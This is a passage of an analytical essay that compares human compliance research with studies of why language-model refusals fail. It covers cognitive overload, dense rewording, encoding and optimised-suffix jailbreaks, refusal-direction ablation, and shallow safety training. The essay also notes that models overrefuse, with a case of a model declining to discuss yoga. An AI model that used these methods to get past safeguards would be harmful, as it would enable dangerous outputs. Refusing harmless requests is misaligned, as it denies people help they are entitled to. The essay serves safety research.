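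The most important limit for refusal concerns prior knowledge. Peters (2017), in *On the Automaticity and Ethics of Belief*, describes experiments by Tobias Richter and colleagues (2009) that used statements such as "soft soap is edible". Load did not lead people to accept falsehoods that contradicted something they knew well. In another experiment, participants had to judge quickly whether the last word of a short sentence was spelled correctly. They were faster and made fewer mistakes when a correctly spelled word completed a true sentence, or a misspelled one a false sentence. They seem to have assessed whether the sentences were true, even though they had no reason to. People can evidently reject a claim quickly when it conflicts with familiar knowledge, and a refusal might be quick for similar reasons.

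### Empty reasons

Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz provided the most famous evidence that agreement can be a habit, in *The mindlessness of ostensibly thoughtful action* (1978). An experimenter asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier and gave no reason, a real reason (being in a rush) or an empty one (having to make copies). When the experimenter had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without a reason, 93% with the empty reason and 94% with the real one. For 20 pages, 24% agreed without a reason, 24% with the empty reason and 42% with the real one.

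Langer and colleagues inferred that people have a habit of agreeing to small requests that come with a reason, the opposite of a refusal script, and that the form of the sentence can trigger it. Dolinski suggests that a request without a reason seems odd and puts people on their guard. If so, oddity lowered compliance at the photocopier but seemed to raise it in the pique experiments. Both results make sense if oddity interrupts people's usual response, which is to agree at the photocopier and to refuse a panhandler.

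The photocopier result is weaker than its fame suggests. The percentages for the small job are consistent with groups of 15 or 16, so the difference between giving no reason and giving an empty one is about five people. Valerie Folkes (1985) repeated part of the experiment and found that people were less willing to help someone who simply didn't want to wait than someone whose reason was outside their control. That is hard to explain if people respond only to the form of the request.

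Dolinski describes a later experiment by Carrie Pollock and colleagues (1998) that supports the original pattern in a different setting. The researchers sold boxes of chocolates, giving some customers a real reason to buy and others an empty one (the chocolates were made of chocolate and came in that box). The empty reason raised interest as much as the real one when the box was $1, but only the real reason helped when it was $5. Habitual agreement therefore seems most likely when little is at stake, which makes it a poor guide to how people respond to a dangerous request.

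### Depletion

In *Acts of Benevolence* (2009), Bob Fennis, Loes Janssen and Kathleen Vohs offered a different reason why people might comply after a demanding exchange. They drew on the theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control uses a limited resource that effort drains and that takes time to recover. They proposed that answering a requester's preliminary questions uses up some of this resource, so people are more likely to follow a simple rule, such as returning a favour, when the charitable request arrives. Their experiments supported this account.

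The underlying theory has done badly in large replications. An earlier meta-analysis had estimated a substantial average depletion effect of about 0.62 standard deviations. Martin Hagger and colleagues (2016) then coordinated a preregistered test in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants and found an effect of 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.15). Vohs herself led a second test, published in 2021, with 36 laboratories and about 3,500 participants. The effect was 0.06, also not statistically significant.

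Neither project tested charitable requests, so people may still comply more after a series of questions. But the results give little reason to attribute this to a depleted resource. Other explanations are possible, such as the sense of acquaintance that conversation creates.

The failures do not count against the distraction experiments. Depletion is supposed to last after a demanding task ends, whereas distraction competes for attention while a person is deciding. Someone who can't follow an argument during a loud conversation may follow it easily once the conversation stops.

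### Refusal as check and refusal as habit

These experiments support two opposing accounts of refusal. In the first, refusal as check, agreeing is the quick response and saying "no" takes thought. The commuter would be inclined to help a friendly volunteer and would decline only after considering the monthly cost. Cognitive load should weaken such refusals, and time to think should restore them.

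In the other account, refusal is a quick, habitual response and agreement takes thought. The commuter would decline as soon as they recognised a street fundraiser, before hearing about the shelter. Load should leave such refusals intact, or even strengthen them by making it harder to think of reasons to agree. A request that did not look like fundraising would not trigger the habit, even without load.

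The table sets out what each hypothesis predicts. Except in the row on harmless requests, it concerns requests that a person would normally refuse.

| Situation | If refusal is a check | If refusal is a habit |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy load, with the request worded plainly | Refusals fall | Refusals stay the same or rise |
| Small disruption alone | Little change, because enough capacity remains for the check | Refusals fall if the disruption hides the cue that normally triggers them |
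| Disruption with reframing | Refusals fall if the disruption occupies people while they hear the reason; a poor reason works about as well as a good one | Refusals fall; a good reason works better than a poor one |
| More time to think | Refusals recover where load had weakened them | Refusals fall if there is a good case for agreeing |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | Mostly compliance, with or without load | Mostly refusal, especially under load |
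| Harmful requests that look harmless | Refusal unless load is heavy | Compliance even without load |

Most of the human evidence on compliance falls in the rows on disruption, where it is hard to interpret. Jacob and colleagues attribute the effects of both oddities in their street experiment to the disruption of a refusal script, and suggest that two disruptions interfere with the script more than one. That fits refusal as habit, but two oddities might also take up more attention than one and so weaken a check. After a disruption, a good reason works no better than a poor one, which favours refusal as check, since people who had begun to think should notice the difference.

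Both hypotheses can apply to language models. The capacity view treats a model's refusal as a check that overload prevents, while the recognition view treats it as closer to a habit that needs the right cue. Neither requires a model to contain two systems like those that some psychologists attribute to people. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls language models "System 2" machines, after a common name for slow, deliberate thought, because they generate text one token at a time. That label doesn't show that refusals are deliberate, since a model can begin its answer with a refusal before writing any reasoning.

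### What could refute each hypothesis

Critics object that dual-process theories can fit almost any result. In the elaboration likelihood model, the same feature of a message can have several roles. An expert's endorsement might be a simple cue for a distracted listener, an argument for an attentive one, and a reason to pay attention for someone undecided. A researcher can explain a rise in compliance after a disruption by saying that the disruption prevented thought, or a fall by saying that it prompted thought.

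Some psychologists also doubt that there are two processes. Albarracin and Wyer discuss a proposal by Arie Kruglanski and colleagues (1999) that people use the same kind of reasoning in both cases. A person might conclude that a claim is true because the evidence is good or because the speaker is an expert, and only the starting point would differ. Albarracin and Wyer accept that an effect of capacity alone does not rule this out. Peters raises a related possibility about the belief experiments, that a single process might remain neutral about a claim in normal conditions and accept it only under load. Belief would then not be the natural first step.

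This dispute over the number of processes doesn't affect the predictions in the table, which concern whether more thought produces more refusals or fewer. To test them, researchers need to establish what the quick response is before running the main experiment. They could do this by giving people a short deadline to answer plain requests. If most people still refuse, refusal is plausibly a habit for that kind of request, and the researchers can't reclassify it as a check after seeing the results.

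Heavy load offers the most direct test. Refusal as check would be hard to defend if a demanding task clearly impaired people's other judgements but left their refusals unchanged. Refusal as habit would be equally hard to defend if load reduced refusals of plainly worded requests that people still recognised. Researchers would have to confirm that recognition, because load can interfere with quick judgements too. In *An ongoing secondary task can reduce the illusory truth effect*, Ly, Bernstein and Newman (2024) found that repeating a claim did less to increase people's belief in it when they also had to do a second task, such as counting the vowels in a word. Load could likewise stop a person from noticing the cue for a habitual refusal.

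Giving people more time to think can also refute either hypothesis. If load has reduced refusals and ample time fails to restore them, a missing check is an unlikely cause. If extra time makes people refuse more often, the habit account's assumption that "no" needs no thought is wrong. The test works only if the requester adds no new arguments during the delay, since those could themselves change the answer.

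The rows on misleading appearance concern what people respond to when they have capacity to spare. Refusal as habit predicts that people will often refuse harmless requests that look harmful. It would fail if they readily agreed to those requests, or if they usually refused harmful requests that looked harmless. If people often complied with these harmful requests even without load, that would count against refusal as check. A defender of refusal as check could reply that people had the capacity to check but saw no reason to. A further experiment could test this by telling them to look for harm.

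A small disruption alone is a less decisive test. If it raises compliance while people still have plenty of attention left, that is evidence against refusal as check. If it has no effect, that counts against refusal as habit only if the researchers can show that the disruption removed the usual cue. Combining disruption with reframing can't refute either hypothesis, because both allow the combination to raise compliance. Even a clear result elsewhere in the table would apply only to the kind of request tested, since the same person might refuse street fundraisers by habit but turn down an expensive subscription only after working out the cost.

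## The view that overload leaves too little capacity to check a request

The capacity view is that overload keeps a model from checking a request. It is the closest counterpart to the idea that distracted people agree because they can't think of objections, and its supporters took their terms from human psychology. Their experiments show that demanding or convoluted prompts often get past refusals, but few of these experiments separate the effect of how demanding a prompt is from the effects of its other differences from a plain request.

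### The overload studies

Educational psychologists use cognitive load theory to explain why learners do badly when a task overloads their working memory, the small store in which people hold information while using it. In 2023, Xu and colleagues applied the theory to jailbreaks, reasoning that a complex prompt might leave a model unable to apply its safety training. They tested ChatGPT and five families of open models. ChatGPT's behavior changed the most. It refused all 520 plainly worded harmful requests in one test set, but when the researchers turned the requests into problems of reasoning from effects back to causes, 88.3% of its answers contained no refusal phrase.

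One of their results fits the capacity view poorly. In some tests, the conversation switched between English and another language, with a harmless exchange first and the harmful question second. Models often answered when the harmful question was in the other language, but mostly refused when it was in English. If switching languages caused the overload, it should have weakened refusals in both orders. Reading a harmful question in a less familiar language may itself be demanding, which would fit the capacity view, but the models might equally have failed to recognize the words that normally lead to a refusal.

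*Cognitive Overload Attack* attributes jailbreaks to competition for limited working memory. The researchers gave models irrelevant tasks to complete before the main question, and increased the load by adding tasks. On 100 ordinary questions, the models' answers became significantly worse as the load grew. Under similar loads, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 211 of 232 harmful questions, and Claude 3 Opus gave unsafe answers to all 232.

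These totals can't show that heavier loads caused more compliance. The researchers stopped testing a question at the first unsafe answer and otherwise moved on to a heavier load, so the total could not fall. Claude 3 Opus failed on 213 of the 232 questions at the lightest load. The questions were also disguised at every level, and the disguise may have caused most of the unsafe answers. A second set of 100 questions supports the view better, because GPT-4 gave no unsafe answers at the two lightest loads and 42 at the third. But each level still used a different mixture of tasks and gave the model another chance to fail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted all six loads, and the researchers reached a 53% success rate against it only after changing both the tasks and the disguise. They also suggest that safety training had not covered this kind of input, which is closer to the recognition view.

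Yadav, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *InfoFlood*, attribute a similar failure to "information overload". They reworded harmful requests in dense, wordy language and tested them on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, revising and retrying failed attempts. Including these retries, 63% to 100% of requests received an answer that an automated judge gave its worst possible score, depending on the model and the set of requests.

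The reworded requests succeeded most often at about 190 to 270 words and less often when they were longer. If the wording worked by overloading the models, longer versions should have worked at least as well as shorter ones. A few hundred words is also a small load for models that can read many thousands. Yadav and colleagues compared how Llama 3.1 8B represented 50 reworded requests, 50 safe ones and 50 plainly harmful ones. On average, the reworded requests were closer to the safe ones (a distance of 0.20) than to the harmful ones (0.56). Some of that closeness may reflect style, but a model that represents a harmful request much like a safe one may fail to refuse it even when it has enough capacity to check it.

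Researchers still use the capacity view to explain new jailbreaks. In *StructBreak*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that process images as well as text. They attribute the models' safety failures to competition between deep reasoning and safety training. Their jailbreak method succeeded 92% of the time on average against six leading models.

### The path-drift comparison

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models*, report some of the most striking figures in favour of the capacity view. They gave 520 harmful requests to two reasoning models from the company DeepSeek, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Low-load prompts were short and had a single goal, while high-load prompts were long, had several parts and included redundant material. The smaller model's refusal rate fell from 21.54% under low load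 to 4.04% under high load, and the larger model's fell from 29.23% to 0.58%.

The paper's later analysis shows that both the high-load and low-load conditions included other jailbreak techniques, so the comparison measures what load adds to an existing jailbreak, not its effect on a plain request. The full method combines the load with a change in the role the prompt gives the model and a structure that guides its reasoning. The high-load figures are refusal rates for the full method, and the low-load figures are refusal rates with only the load removed.

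The paper also reports what happened without each of the other parts.

| Version of the jailbreak | Refusals, 14-billion model | Refusals, 32-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 4.04% | 0.58% |
| Without the load | 21.54% | 29.23% |
| Without the change of role | 37.50% | 15.77% |
| Without the guiding structure | 42.69% | 16.73% |

Load made a larger difference in the bigger model than in the smaller one. Two models are too few to tell whether size was responsible.

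These figures also do not isolate the effect of demand, because the high-load prompts differed in length and content as well. The extra material may have taken up capacity, but it may also have made the request look less like those the models had learned to refuse. A matched control would have helped, such as a prompt of the same length and on the same topics but with no extra task.

The scoring also adds some uncertainty. Huang and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained one of a list of phrases, such as apologies, so a model that lost track of a long prompt and never reached the harmful part would count as not refusing. A separate automated judge found harmful content in 94% and 96% of the two models' answers to the full jailbreak, which suggests most of these failures to refuse were real. But those figures are for the full method, so they do not show how much harmful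 content the load added.

### Whether a model has a capacity to exhaust

A transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models, does not tire as people do. It passes every token through the same fixed series of layers, so a token in a difficult prompt gets about as much processing as one in an easy prompt, and a long prompt gets more processing in total than a short one. People can also attend to only a few things at once, whereas a transformer can draw on the earlier text at each step through a mechanism called attention.

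However, pieces of text can compete for influence. Attention gives each earlier position *j* a score *s*ⱼ, which measures its relevance to the current step, and converts the scores into weights:

*a*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ)

Attention weights always add up to one, so adding text takes weight away from the existing text. Suppose the word that marks a request as dangerous scores 5 points higher than every other word. It gets about 60% of the weight among 100 other words, but only about 1.5% among 10,000. Real models combine many sets of attention weights and can learn larger gaps between scores, so the example shows only that dilution is possible.

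In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) tested whether dilution explains a known weakness of language models. In the N-back task, a standard test of human working memory, a person sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. Gong gave the task to 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Like people, the models did worse as N increased and were easily misled by lures, letters that match one at the wrong distance. When N was 2, the typical model wrongly reported a match for 79% of lures that were one place off, compared with 4% of other non-matching letters.

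When N was between 2 and 4, the parts of the model most important for the task failed to attend to the right letter in only 7% to 16% of missed matches. If dilution had caused the errors, this should have happened far more often. Gong also trained a simple classifier to distinguish true matches from lures using the models' internal activations. With N at 2, it correctly identified 95% of the lures that the typical model had mistaken for matches. The models had computed where the matching letter was, but made little use of it in their answers.

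Gong confirmed this by changing the models' internal processing and measuring performance with *d′*, which is zero at chance and rises as a model gets better at separating matches from non-matches. Sharpening the models' attention raised *d′* by only about 0.05. Weakening the representation of the competing letters raised it in 42 of 43 tests, typically by 0.60. The limit therefore comes mainly from interference when the model turns stored information into a decision.

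A refusal could fail in the same way. A model might represent a request as harmful, but other content might keep that representation from determining how the answer begins. Albarracin and Wyer found something similar in distracted students, who could still judge each consequence of a proposal but did not combine those judgements into an opinion. The explanation remains a conjecture for models, because Gong studied letters, not refusals. The interference in the N-back task came from items of the same kind as the target. If refusals are vulnerable to similar interference, a prompt full of other requests that the model must decide whether to help with should weaken them more than an equal amount of unrelated arithmetic.

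### How much load affects other tasks

A load can impair a model without making the prompt longer. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) gave five open models the same reasoning problems presented in different ways. Scrambling the order of the statements in a prompt, without removing any, lowered accuracy on mathematical problems from 89.5% to 55.1%. On problems that required following a chain of facts, replacing one stated detail with one the model had to infer lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 54.4%.

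Giving the models a second task had much smaller effects. On the mathematical problems, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 82.2% when the models also had to count keywords, and did not fall when they had to remember a few words. The largest drop from any second task was 6.5 percentage points, on analogies. Some overload studies report far larger drops in refusal rates, which suggests that something besides load contributes to those jailbreaks. This is a loose comparison, though, because refusals might be more fragile than reasoning.

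Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, asked models about sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender", which people under cognitive load tend to misread as the more plausible reverse. Arithmetic problems interrupted the sentence, and the model had to ignore them in one condition and solve them in another. Comparing the two conditions separates the effect of solving the problems from the effect of having them in the prompt.

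GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini had more trouble understanding implausible sentences when they solved the arithmetic problems than when they ignored them. The effect was small for o3-mini and o4-mini, the two reasoning models, which stayed close to perfect in every condition. For GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, the problems caused difficulty just by cluttering the prompt, and having to solve them made no clear further difference. Without the condition in which models ignored the problems, all seven results would have looked like effects of load. Overload jailbreaks need the same control, because their extra tasks also clutter the prompt.

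In the most careful test of a shared capacity, *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items in sequences of increasing length. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then collapsed. The median limit was 50 items, and no model managed more than 627. Models can therefore exhaust a specific ability on inputs far shorter than the longest they can accept.

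The researchers then gave Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 a second task to do while counting, and ran each combination five times. As controls, they added undemanding material of similar length, and the models could still count to between 90% and 103% of their usual limits. Following a chain of references lowered Claude Sonnet 5's limit to 67% of normal. Applying a rule to a grid lowered Gemini's to 81%, but that was not reliably different from the 91% it reached with a control of matched length.

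Another second task appeared to lower the limits by 36% and 28% when the researchers ran it once, but over five runs it had no more effect than the controls. Dai and Fan conclude that there is evidence for a shared capacity from only one load per model, and that even this could reflect other kinds of interference. Some loads impair some abilities in current models, but the effect depends heavily on the combination, so a study of refusals would have to measure it directly and over repeated runs.

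### Refusal as a dropped secondary instruction

Supporters of the capacity view could argue that load affects secondary instructions first, without claiming that an overloaded model has too little processing for everything. Similarly, someone concentrating on a difficult conversation while driving may follow the conversation well but forget to buy milk on the way home. Psychologists call remembering to carry out such an intention prospective memory.

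Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, looked for a similar pattern in o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. The prompts combined a writing task with a formatting rule, such as writing entirely in capital letters, and most also added questions or another task. Programs, rather than another model, checked whether the answers followed the rule. With only the writing task, the models followed the rule 86% to 89% of the time. Adding five arithmetic problems reduced this to between 67% and 72%.

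Refusal could be a secondary instruction of this kind. Most of a model's training rewards it for producing what the prompt asks for, and safety training adds a rule about when not to. Every part of a demanding prompt relates to the main task, but the rule matters mainly when the model begins to answer. If the model begins with something other than a refusal, it continues from what it has written, and the rule may have little further influence. The model could then give a competent answer to a request it should have declined. In this version of the view, overload only has to interfere with the decision whether to refuse, so the view is compatible with Gong's results.

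The overload view also predicts that a reminder should help. In Mittal's experiment, prompts that stated the rule prominently and repeated a reminder at the end raised compliance with the rule to between 90% and 100%. But those prompts also left out the original writing task, so some of the recovery may have come from the lighter load rather than the reminder.

Reminders had mixed effects in the overload study by Xu and colleagues. On the effect-to-cause problems, an added instruction to consider safety reduced ChatGPT's rate of answers without a refusal phrase from 88.3% to 61.7%, but made Llama 2 13B slightly less likely to refuse. With veiled wording, ChatGPT's rate barely changed, from 32.3% to 31.8%. ChatGPT's improvement on the effect-to-cause problems is what one would expect if it had recognised the harm but failed to apply the rule against helping. Its result with veiled wording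 fits a failure of recognition better, because a reminder to refuse harmful requests does little when a request doesn't look harmful.

Huang and colleagues had more success by inserting a safety reminder into a model's written reasoning. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's refusal rate rose from 11.73% to 83.27%, and two other models also improved considerably. But they were countering the effect of a role given to the model and did not test a heavy load. A strong enough reminder could also make a model refuse more requests of every kind, so an experiment would need to include harmless requests to show that the reminder had restored the model's judgement.

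The kinds of rules that models forgot give another reason to doubt this view. Compliance fell most for rules about how to end an answer, by 50 percentage points for DeepSeek when Mittal added a single arithmetic problem. Models mostly kept following rules against using certain words or punctuation. Mittal's explanation is that a model can apply a prohibition at every token, but has to remember a rule about the ending until it gets there. A safety policy is largely a set of prohibitions, and a refusal usually comes at the start of an answer, so a safety policy should be among the rules that load affects least.

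That comparison isn't conclusive, because each type of rule had only six examples. The programs also checked the whole answer, so a model that ended its essay correctly and then did the arithmetic could still fail. Applying a safety policy also requires judging what a request is for, which a word ban does not. More basically, formatting rules are part of the prompt, while safety training stores the policy in the model's parameters. Later text can't bury the policy, but it can bury the information needed to apply it.

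### Whether the answers should suffer too

Giving accurate, detailed help with a dangerous technical problem usually takes more work than recognising that the problem is dangerous. A model with too little capacity left to recognise the danger should therefore also struggle to give that help. If overloaded models still answer such requests well, that would count against the simplest version of the capacity view.

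The overload studies provide little evidence on this. Xu and colleagues counted answers without refusal phrases as successes and did not assess their quality. They also scored a sample of ChatGPT's answers with two programs trained on human preferences, but a low score could mean that an answer was harmful, unhelpful or both. In *Cognitive Overload Attack*, heavier loads made answers to ordinary questions worse, as the view predicts, but the judges of the harmful answers assessed whether they were unsafe, not whether they were correct.

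Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured accuracy by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained versions of Llama 3.1 to refuse questions about biology or mathematics, then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they instead reworded mathematical problems to mention dangerous subjects, which triggered the model's existing safety training. They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that a jailbreak removes:

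tax = (*B* − *J*) / *B*

*B* is the accuracy of the original model, before it learned to refuse, and *J* is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answered. If accuracy fell from 90% to 45%, the tax would be 50%. Because *J* excludes refusals, the tax measures the drop in answer quality separately from how often the jailbreak gets an answer.

The loss of accuracy varied greatly between jailbreaks with similar success rates. Some that used another model to rewrite the prompt reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. One that filled a long prompt with examples of a model answering such questions reduced it very little. Refusals can therefore fail while the model remains almost as able to answer, even when the input is very long. The large losses do not show that capacity ran out either, because rewriting a question can remove or obscure information needed to answer it.

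Recent models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. An Anthropic paper, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured their accuracy on five sets of scientific questions. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, with reasoning set to maximum, lost 7.7%. For each jailbreak, the researchers used the best result from ten ways of asking the questions, so users who try fewer might see larger losses.

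Some details of this study favour the capacity view. The loss was greater on the questions that needed the most reasoning (21.8%) than on those that mostly needed recall (12.0%), and it tended to be larger when a jailbreak added more tokens. Zhu and colleagues suggest that complex jailbreaks may compete with reasoning for the same capacity, but they did not test this. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks put the question into code, and Haiku 4.5 often failed to decode it. Those failures lower accuracy because the model cannot read the question, rather than because it understands the question but has too little capacity left to solve it.

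Opus 4.6 keeps more than 90% of its accuracy on difficult science questions, so it probably has enough capacity to recognise an obviously dangerous request. A general lack of capacity is therefore an unlikely explanation for failures in the most capable models. It remains plausible for weaker models, although in agent tests by Hadeliya and colleagues, one model refused less as its performance declined and another refused more.

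This objection doesn't rule out the idea that the model drops a secondary instruction, since the main answer could still be good. But the idea makes the view harder to refute, because no measurement of answer quality can count against it if bad answers are evidence of exhausted capacity and good answers are evidence that the model dropped refusal first. Supporters can avoid this problem by predicting what else should fail. If load causes models to drop secondary instructions, a load that stops them refusing should also disrupt other instructions of similar difficulty, such as a rule to begin certain answers with a warning. If refusals fail while the model still follows comparable instructions, load is probably not the cause.

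### Small disruptions and lasting overload

Overload jailbreaks and disrupt-then-reframe both involve confusion, but they have different structures. In the note-card studies, the salesperson cleared up the odd price before residents had to answer. An overload prompt makes a much larger demand, and the model has to answer with all the extra material still in its context. The prompt also need not contain any reason to agree.

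In the tuition-fee experiment by Kardes and colleagues, unresolved confusion went with more resistance. The success of disrupt-then-reframe is therefore poor evidence that overloaded people comply, and it can't support the claim that overloaded models fail for the same reason.

Experiments in which people watch for flashes or digits while taking in a message are closer to overload prompts, because the extra task continues throughout. But those experiments measured attitudes and beliefs rather than compliance, and the effect of load on belief has not replicated consistently. The capacity view also gives no reason to expect disrupt-then-reframe to work on models, because a brief oddity that the next sentence explains would add almost no load. If it made a model comply with a request that it otherwise refused, something other than load would have to be the cause.

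## The view that unusual input is not recognised as something to refuse

According to the recognition view, a model refuses when an input resembles the requests it learned to refuse, and safety training covers far fewer kinds of input than the model can understand. A model can therefore understand an unusual harmful request, have plenty of capacity left to evaluate it, and still answer. Similarly, a spam filter that has learned to look for certain phrases will let through a scam that avoids them and block an honest message that contains one.

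Among the explanations of human compliance, the closest match is the refusal script, which a request for 37 cents may fail to trigger.

### Mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) set out an early version of this view in *Jailbroken*. A model learns to read many languages, formats and styles in pre-training, but safety training uses a smaller and less varied set of examples. They called it mismatched generalisation when a model's abilities extend to a new kind of input but its safety training does not. They also described a separate problem, competing objectives, in which a prompt makes a model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to be safe.

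Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. GPT-4 answered 3% of the plain requests and Claude v1.3 answered none. When the request and the answer were both in an encoding that most people can't read, GPT-4 answered 34% and Claude 38%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, answered only 3% and gave unclear responses to another 91%, which they attributed to its inability to understand such input.

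The more capable model was therefore more vulnerable, which is hard for the capacity view to explain. A supporter could reply that decoding the request used up capacity that GPT-4 needed to check it. The result also complicates the recognition view. When only the request was encoded, GPT-4 answered 9% of requests and Claude answered none, so unfamiliar input alone was not enough, and the form of the answer also mattered.

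Some other results fit both views. GPT-4 answered 44% of the harmful requests, and Claude 47%, when those requests came with a series of unrelated ones. Wei and colleagues counted this as mismatched generalisation, because safety training probably contained few such prompts. But the unrelated requests are much like the extra tasks in the overload studies, so a supporter of the capacity view could also cite this result as evidence.

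The evidence was also indirect, because OpenAI and Anthropic had not published their safety training data and Wei and colleagues could not check which kinds of input it covered. The explanation is circular if the only evidence that an input lay outside the training is that it worked as a jailbreak. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still attributes jailbreaks to safety training that fits its examples too closely.

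A result from Claude v1.3 avoids the circularity. The model refused every harmful request that used role play, and Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play. The model also refused a harmless request presented in the same way, so the training had apparently taught it to refuse role-play prompts regardless of their content.

### Safety training that stops after the first few words

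Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked at where in an answer safety training has its effect. At each step of an answer, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. They took 330 harmful requests with harmful answers already written, and compared the probabilities from a safety-trained model with those from the same model before that training:

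*D*ₖ = KL( π_trained(· | *x*, *y*₍<ₖ₎) ‖ π_base(· | *x*, *y*₍<ₖ₎) )

Here *x* is the request, *y*₍<ₖ₎ is the part of the answer before token *k*, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and larger the more they differ. For Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model continued it much as the model without safety training would.

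A further experiment suggests why safety training produces this shortcut. Without safety training, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues started its answers with a short refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. In ordinary text, people who begin by refusing seldom go on to help, and the model learned that pattern in pre-training. Safety training can therefore prevent most harmful answers by making a few opening phrases more likely. The safety-trained version began 96.1% of its answers to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

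The usual training methods do little to correct this. People who write example answers rarely write ones that start to help with a harmful request and then stop. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so if these already begin with a refusal, it never penalises what the model would have written after a different opening.

An unusual input then needs to change only the opening of the answer. This may be why the form of the answer mattered so much in the encoding experiment, since an encoded reply is unlikely to begin with a stock English refusal. Shallow safety training explains why a model that misses a harmful request has such difficulty recovering, but not why it misses the request in the first place. The training would have the same effect if overload had caused the mistake.

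Later work indicates that this depends on the training method. Qi and colleagues made models more robust by training them on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a standard training method with a staged one in three models. The staged method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard one between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer.

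### The refusal direction

As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. A direction is a particular pattern in those numbers, which can be strong or weak. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one that goes with refusing. They averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted:

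*r* = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

They measured the activations between the end of the instruction and the start of the model's answer. Different layers and positions gave different candidates for *r*, and they kept the one that had the most effect on refusals.

They did this for 13 open models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. When they removed the pattern from a model's activations, the model refused far fewer of 100 harmful requests. When they added it, the model refused harmless ones. One Gemma model declined to describe the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the pattern barely changed most models' scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, so refusal depended on something largely separate from the abilities a model needs to answer. A request that failed to produce the pattern would therefore get an answer of normal quality.

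They also tested how a jailbreak affects the refusal signal. They gave Qwen 1.8B Chat 128 harmful requests in three versions: unchanged, followed by a meaningless string that a program had optimised to defeat refusals, and followed by a random string of the same length. The signal stayed strong with the random string but fell to about the level of a harmless request with the optimised one. The parts of the model that contributed most to the signal normally drew on the words of the request, but they drew on the optimised string instead when it was present.

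Extra text can draw attention away from a request, as the capacity view requires, but the comparison with a random string shows that the text's content mattered here rather than its length. The result also rules out the simplest form of the recognition view, in which any odd input gets past refusals. A random string is odd, but it leaves the harmful wording visible. Arditi and colleagues studied only one small model and one optimised string, so other jailbreaks may work differently.

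Later studies found more than one refusal direction. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Tom Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) in which families of directions could control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions for 11 kinds of request that a model might decline, including dangerous, incomplete and impossible ones. These directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Strengthening any of them had almost the same effect: the model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The directions differed mainly in how the model worded its refusal.

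Removing the direction for dangerous requests almost ended refusals of those requests, but models still declined about 30% to 50% of the incomplete, ambiguous or impossible requests. Models therefore rely partly on a different mechanism when they decline because they can't tell what the user wants than when they decline because a request is harmful. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) studied a reasoning model whose refusals depended on its written reasoning as well as its activations.

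### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent something other than refusal, such as danger. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal by measuring activations at the last token of the user's text and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that chat software adds to end the user's turn.

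They then examined the models' mistakes, which were harmful requests the models had answered and harmless ones they had refused. The harmful requests that were answered looked like other harmful requests at the end of the user's text, but like answered harmless requests at the end of the whole prompt. The harmless requests that were refused showed the reverse pattern. The models had correctly distinguished harmful from harmless requests, but that distinction did not determine whether they refused.

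To confirm that the two signals do different things, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Strengthening the harm signal for a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal signal left it at "No". The directions for the two signals had a similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

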